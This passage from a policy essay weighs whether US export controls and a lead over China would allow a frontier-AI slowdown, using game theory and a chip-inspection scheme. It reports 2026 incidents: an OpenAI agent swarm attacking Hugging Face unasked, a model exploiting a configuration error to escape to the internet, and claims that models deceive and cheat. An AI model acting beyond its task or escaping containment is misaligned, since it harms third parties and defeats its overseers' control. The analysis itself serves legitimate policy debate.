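The charge also applies to the Trump administration. While the White House was trying to remove state laws in the name of American leadership, the Commerce Department was approving chips for China. By 11 May 2026 it had cleared nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described by Lau and colleagues. Tencent was cleared to buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000, though the Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies.

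Beijing's import limits have kept most of those chips out. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have access to computing power equal to 2.8 million H100s. If all 880,000 chips had arrived and each matched an H200, they would have increased that total by nearly a third and, by the same formula as before, shortened the American lead by about two months. Even the roughly 89,000 chips that Nvidia seems to have sold in the quarter to October would shorten it by about a week, slightly more than Alexander's upper estimate for safety rules. These figures are rough because ChinaTalk's total is uncertain, but chip sales on the approved scale would shorten the lead far more than the state laws would.

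Sacks can consistently support both deregulation and chip exports. Transformer quotes him defining winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", and both policies serve that goal if it means market share. But this defence weakens the fourth step of the argument against safety rules, because a company doesn't lose the world market by releasing a model a week late. Fear of a small delay makes most sense if you expect the first country with very powerful AI to gain lasting control, and anyone who expects that should be most reluctant to sell China chips. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

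Alexander finds a second inconsistency among people who say chip shortages have made Chinese developers more inventive. By that reasoning, strict safety rules should help American developers, because the rules would also leave them with less computing power. He has not found anyone who accepts this conclusion.

The charge does not apply to everyone who makes the race argument. Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate Jensen Huang, but that does not show that he wants the company to sell to China. Mike Johnson was Speaker when the House passed its ban on state AI laws, and he now supports adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

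## Would slowing frontier AI be unilateral disarmament?

The pauses that American AI companies took in 2026 lasted days or weeks. The best Chinese models trail by four to eight months, so the pauses used up little of the lead. A slowdown of a year or two would use up all of it if Chinese developers kept their pace. They might slow down too, because they learn so much from American models. The two governments could also agree to slow down together, but so far they have agreed only to talk and to report incidents to each other.

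### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. In August OpenAI paused some of its training and moved resources into safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, for models that OpenAI was preparing to release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

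OpenAI's next pause was broader but shorter. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its closed research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which quotes OpenAI on the length.

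Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) for several weeks. It announced the pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

The table compares these pauses with a seven-month lead, the average Epoch AI measured between 2023 and 2025. The last two rows show the "extra year or two" that Dario Amodei hopes to gain.

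| Slowdown | Length | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | 14 days | 7% |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 11 days | 5% |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Several weeks | 3% for each week |
| One extra year | 12 months | 171% |
| Two extra years | 24 months | 343% |

The percentages for the pauses overstate how much they reduced the US lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped only some of their work and other American developers carried on. The lead shrinks by the full length of a pause only if every leading American developer stops.

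### What Amodei proposes

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. AI systems now help build their successors, which he thinks has drastically sped up progress since about the summer. He also fears that within six to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

In 2023 he saw little sense in a slowdown because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could use extra time to study how to prevent this. He wants companies to take long enough to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have, but he does not want training to stop.

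Amodei's plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company, with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies would need government support because they are legally difficult. Competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

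Amodei also argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead Chinese projects (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). If they slowed further, he expects Chinese developers would take the risks that American companies are trying to prevent. If those developers avoided an accident, he thinks they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

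He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Besides tighter chip controls, the essay calls for action against the theft of model parameters and unauthorised distillation. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he thinks these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law with five elements. One is a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and Anthropic already applies a version internally, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei says the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.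 Amodei also backs the MATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China.

An UnHerd headline calls the plan a gift to China (Leavy, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*). That would be true of a long American slowdown that China ignored, but Amodei's limit rules this out. Bauschard objects from the opposite direction, saying that Amodei warns AI may escape human control yet assumes Chinese AI would obey Beijing. This is not quite fair, since Amodei considers both possibilities. But Bauschard also asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, when drones also need minerals, factories and trained units. The passage he quotes does not explain this.

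Anthropic would also gain commercially from parts of the plan. In July it was already urging tighter export controls, saying that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

### How much slowing would the lead allow?

Companies can slow down without stopping. If American developers worked at 80% of their normal speed while Chinese developers kept theirs, a seven-month lead would last 35 months. At half speed, it would last 14 months.

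These figures assume that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this. It puts China six to seven months behind, but estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow American work. It compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. Chinese developers can copy methods that American companies have already tested, and buy training data months later at a much lower price.

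The estimate comes largely from IFP. Leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as leading Chinese ones, which IFP thinks should produce a lead of about 13 months. Based partly on DeepSeek's published experiments, IFP estimates that distillation erases about half of that lead. ChinaTalk acknowledges that such evidence is scarce.

If the estimate is roughly right, Chinese developers would catch up quickly at first during an American slowdown. As they got closer, they would have less to copy and need to make more discoveries themselves, with far fewer chips. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American developers' computing power, or on their use of AI in research, would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* makes a similar argument and adds that China's six leading AI companies together earn about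 a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

ChinaTalk is more optimistic about delaying releases. If American companies held back each finished model for another six months, Chinese developers would also have to wait about six months longer to learn from it. But delaying release does not slow progress inside the company. It could not have prevented the escape that led to OpenAI's August pause, because that model was unreleased.

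Better defences against distillation would change how much a slowdown reduces the American lead. Anthropic says its new measures appear to have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the measures last, China should fall further behind. But its progress would then depend less on American models, so each month of American delay would shorten the lead by closer to a full month.

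### Can chip controls pay for a slowdown?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the view that a country should race to AGI, so its government should avoid slowing its own developers and try to slow its competitor's. Amodei rejects the first part but accepts the second. Controls on China would lengthen the US lead, and American developers could spend some of the added time on safety.

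With a seven-month lead, the United States would need five more months of lead to slow down for a year without falling behind. The formula that converts a compute ratio into months implies that the US advantage in installed compute would have to rise from about 8:1 to between 13:1 and 24:1, depending on how fast training runs grow and methods improve. New chips could raise the ratio to 13:1 within a year if smuggling stopped. A two-year slowdown would require at least 43:1, far above any current estimate of the ratio.

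Controls can therefore offset a moderate slowdown, but not two years of delay while China keeps going. Amodei expects controls to widen the lead over three to five years but fears a dangerous swarm within one, so the wider lead may come too late. If American developers slowed down by using fewer chips, they would also give up some of the advantage that the controls created.

### How the controls look from Beijing

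Amodei wants China to join a slowdown while the United States keeps as large a lead as possible. The state-run Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called his plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

State media give the official line, which may differ from what Chinese leaders think in private. But the objection has a reasonable basis, because an agreement that froze both countries' progress while the chip controls stayed in force would preserve the American lead. After Washington restricted remote access in November, He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said the United States needed to take concrete steps to address the problems it had introduced. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*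 (2026) reports his comments and the opposition of China's foreign and commerce ministries.

Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could have a worse result than failed negotiations, because Beijing might think it was running out of time to act. He cites a March 2025 FP Analytics report, which suggested that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the advantage became lasting.

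So far, the controls have not stopped Beijing from talking. Xi Jinping called for closer coordination on AI safety on 19 November, the day the rental rule took effect, and China extended its suspension of the minerals ban five days later. Neither step shows that Beijing would accept limits on its own developers.

Removing the controls first would not necessarily help either. China would have less reason to feel contained, but more chips would also give it a better chance of winning the race. Washington could instead offer to relax some controls in return for limits on frontier AI that it could verify, though the United States would have to accept a smaller lead.

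### When does racing pay?

Game theory shows why two governments might race even if both would prefer to slow down. In the tables below, each pair of numbers gives the value of an outcome to the United States first and China second. Leading alone is worth 10, finishing level is worth 5 and falling behind is worth 0. If people lose control of AI, both countries get −20. These values are illustrative.

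Suppose the risk of losing control is zero if both countries slow down, 5% if one races and 10% if both do. A country that races alone has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5.

| Low risk | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 5, 5 | −1, 8.5 |
| **US races** | 8.5, −1 | 2.5, 2.5 |

The United States and China each get a higher payoff by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2.5, though each would get 5 if both slowed down. *Axios* described the same prisoner's dilemma among AI laboratories.

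Now suppose the risk is 20% if one country races and 30% if both do.

| High risk | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 5, 5 | −4, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, −4 | −2.5, −2.5 |

If China slows, the United States now does better by slowing too. Mutual restraint is stable because neither country gains by abandoning it. But mutual racing is also stable, because a country that slows alone gets −4 instead of −2.5. Each government would slow only if it thought the other was at least 60% likely to do the same.

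Let p be the risk when one country races. Restraint is the better answer to restraint when:

p > (value of leading alone − value of finishing level) / (value of leading alone + cost of losing control)

With these numbers, the risk must exceed 5/30, or about 17%. The threshold is lower if the catastrophe would be worse or if leading alone is worth less. If leading alone were worth only 6, because the other country would soon copy the winning model, a 4% risk would be enough. Arbel and Tokson doubt that anyone can win outright, so they would favor slowing down at levels of risk where someone who expects the winner to gain lasting control would still want to race.

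Verification could make restraint stable even when the risk is low. Suppose each country in the first table can catch the other cheating early enough to resume racing. A country that cheats gets 8.5 if it escapes detection but only 2.5 if it is caught. Once the chance of detection passes about 58%, cheating yields less on average than restraint.

Theorists disagree about whether the danger can restrain governments. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which rivals race however large the catastrophe would be. If a rival is going to deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, a government faces the same risk whether it races or not, so only the prize affects its decision. The conclusion is weaker if a second racer makes a disaster more likely. In the second table, if the risk when both race were 40% instead of 30%, slowing down would be the better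 choice even if China raced.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The race may involve more than the US and China, however. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not automatically bind the least cautious of these projects.

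Both tables support one part of the charge of unilateral disarmament, because slowing alone against a determined rival leaves a country worse off. But the tables equate slowing alone with falling behind, even though a country that starts seven months ahead can slow for a while and still finish first.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman included such a head start in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), probably the best-known model of an AI race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model. Each team has a capability level, set by chance, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, since precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds powerful AI first, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster.

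A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If another team wins safely, its payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's victory is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Its victory would then be worth at most s − Δ, while letting the leader win would be worth (1 − e)s. The follower will cut its safety to win only if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader can therefore take precautions up to this level without losing:

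leader's safety = lead / enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity reduces the chance of disaster to 60%. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can choose complete safety.

The risk grows with the number of teams. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Ignorance can make the race safer. With two teams, the risk falls to 50% if neither knows its own or its rival's capability, because a team cannot tell that its rival is close behind. These numbers illustrate how the model works and are not predictions about real AI.

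The formula fits both arguments about export controls. Amodei wants to increase the lead, which would let American developers be more careful. Those who worry about Beijing's reaction think the controls also increase enmity. If the controls doubled both the lead and the enmity, the leader would take no more precautions than before. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, since Beijing denounced the controls but kept asking for talks on safety.

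The model leaves out some important possibilities. Its teams choose their safety level only once, and they cannot make agreements or learn from small accidents the way OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face.

### What the companies and governments have offered

Employees of frontier AI companies raised the question of pace in an open letter in July 2026, two months before Amodei's first essay. The heads of competing companies supported the essay. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier", and Alberto reports support from Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Kumari reports that Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

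Washington and Beijing held their first formal talks on AI in 2024, under Biden. In September 2026, when Xi visited Washington, the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks, which the American side calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *Axios* reported that the next exchange was due by November. The channel could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other, but it does not require either country to slow AI development.

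Xi proposed more cooperation on AI before he and Trump met again in Shenzhen, Stan (2026) reports in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*. At the meeting on 19 November, Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump said in Shenzhen the same day that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

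Americans often argue that the United States cannot slow down because China will not. In Shenzhen, however, Trump was the one who rejected common rules. Xi has called for coordination, but only in general terms that commit China to nothing, and he has good reason to welcome talks that might slow the leading country.

The United States and China agreed to draw up an action plan for their whole relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that they remained far apart on AI chips and export controls. Analysts told CNA (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026) that the new chip restrictions could test the improvement in relations. The presidents' next chance to talk is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

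Kumari reports that Amodei describes several levels of agreement that would be easier to reach than a general slowdown. The US and China could ban certain dangerous uses of AI, test models for acute risks, create a global standards body or limit how fast AI improves itself. He thinks a broad limit on progress would be much harder, because the reward for cheating could be enormous. Any agreement would need either strong verification or a scope narrow enough that cheating could not bring a decisive military advantage.

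### Checking an agreement by counting chips

Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can check what researchers know. Few factories can make advanced AI chips or the memory they need. Each factory could record the serial number of every chip it made, and each data centre could declare the chips it held. Inspectors would then visit data centres and compare the chips there with these records. The location checks proposed to prevent smuggling could help inspectors between visits.

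If an agreement banned training runs of more than 10²⁷ operations, a violator would need about 80,000 H100s to complete one in a year, at the speed assumed in the earlier training example. A data centre that size would have about as much computing power as Huawei's in Horinger. Satellite images and electricity records would probably reveal the violator's data centre, but not what its chips were calculating.

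To build a secret centre from registered chips, the cheat would have to remove them from declared sites. If a share f of the registered chips is missing and inspectors look for k chips chosen at random, the chance that they notice is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

ChinaTalk estimates that China has chips equal to about 1.8 million H100s within its borders, so 80,000 would be about 4% of them. Inspectors who tried to find 70 randomly chosen chips would have about a 96% chance of discovering that some were missing, well above the 58% needed to deter cheating in the low-risk game.

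Random checks cannot find chips that were never registered. The gap between the low and high ends of ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggled chips is large enough to fill 14 secret data centres with 80,000 H100s each. China could also fail to declare some of the chips it makes itself. For the register to be accurate, Chinese companies would have to declare chips they were never allowed to have, and Washington would probably have to promise not to punish them for it.

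Even a complete count of chips would not show how a country used them, because the same hardware can train a model or answer customers' questions. Inspectors could examine records of the work, or require slow connections between groups of chips to make it hard to train a large model across them. But reinforcement learning uses much of its computing power to generate answers, so it can look like serving customers. In September OpenAI paused internal use of its frontier models as well as training, so a rule that covered only training might miss part of the danger.

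A fixed limit would also weaken over time, so the two governments would have to keep lowering it. If better methods continue to halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months, after two years a legal training run could produce a model that once needed eight times the limit. A country could also expel the inspectors and start a banned run with chips it already had, so an agreement would give the other side a warning but could not physically stop a breach.

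Each government would also have to let inspectors from the other country or a neutral body into its most valuable data centres. Anthropic has started working with outside evaluators, but it chose them itself and they do not answer to a foreign government. Inspectors could see more than the agreement required, including how far each country's AI had advanced. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, such knowledge can make a race more dangerous, because a leader who finds a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. Inspections are safer if they reveal as little as possible beyond whether each side is keeping to the limit.
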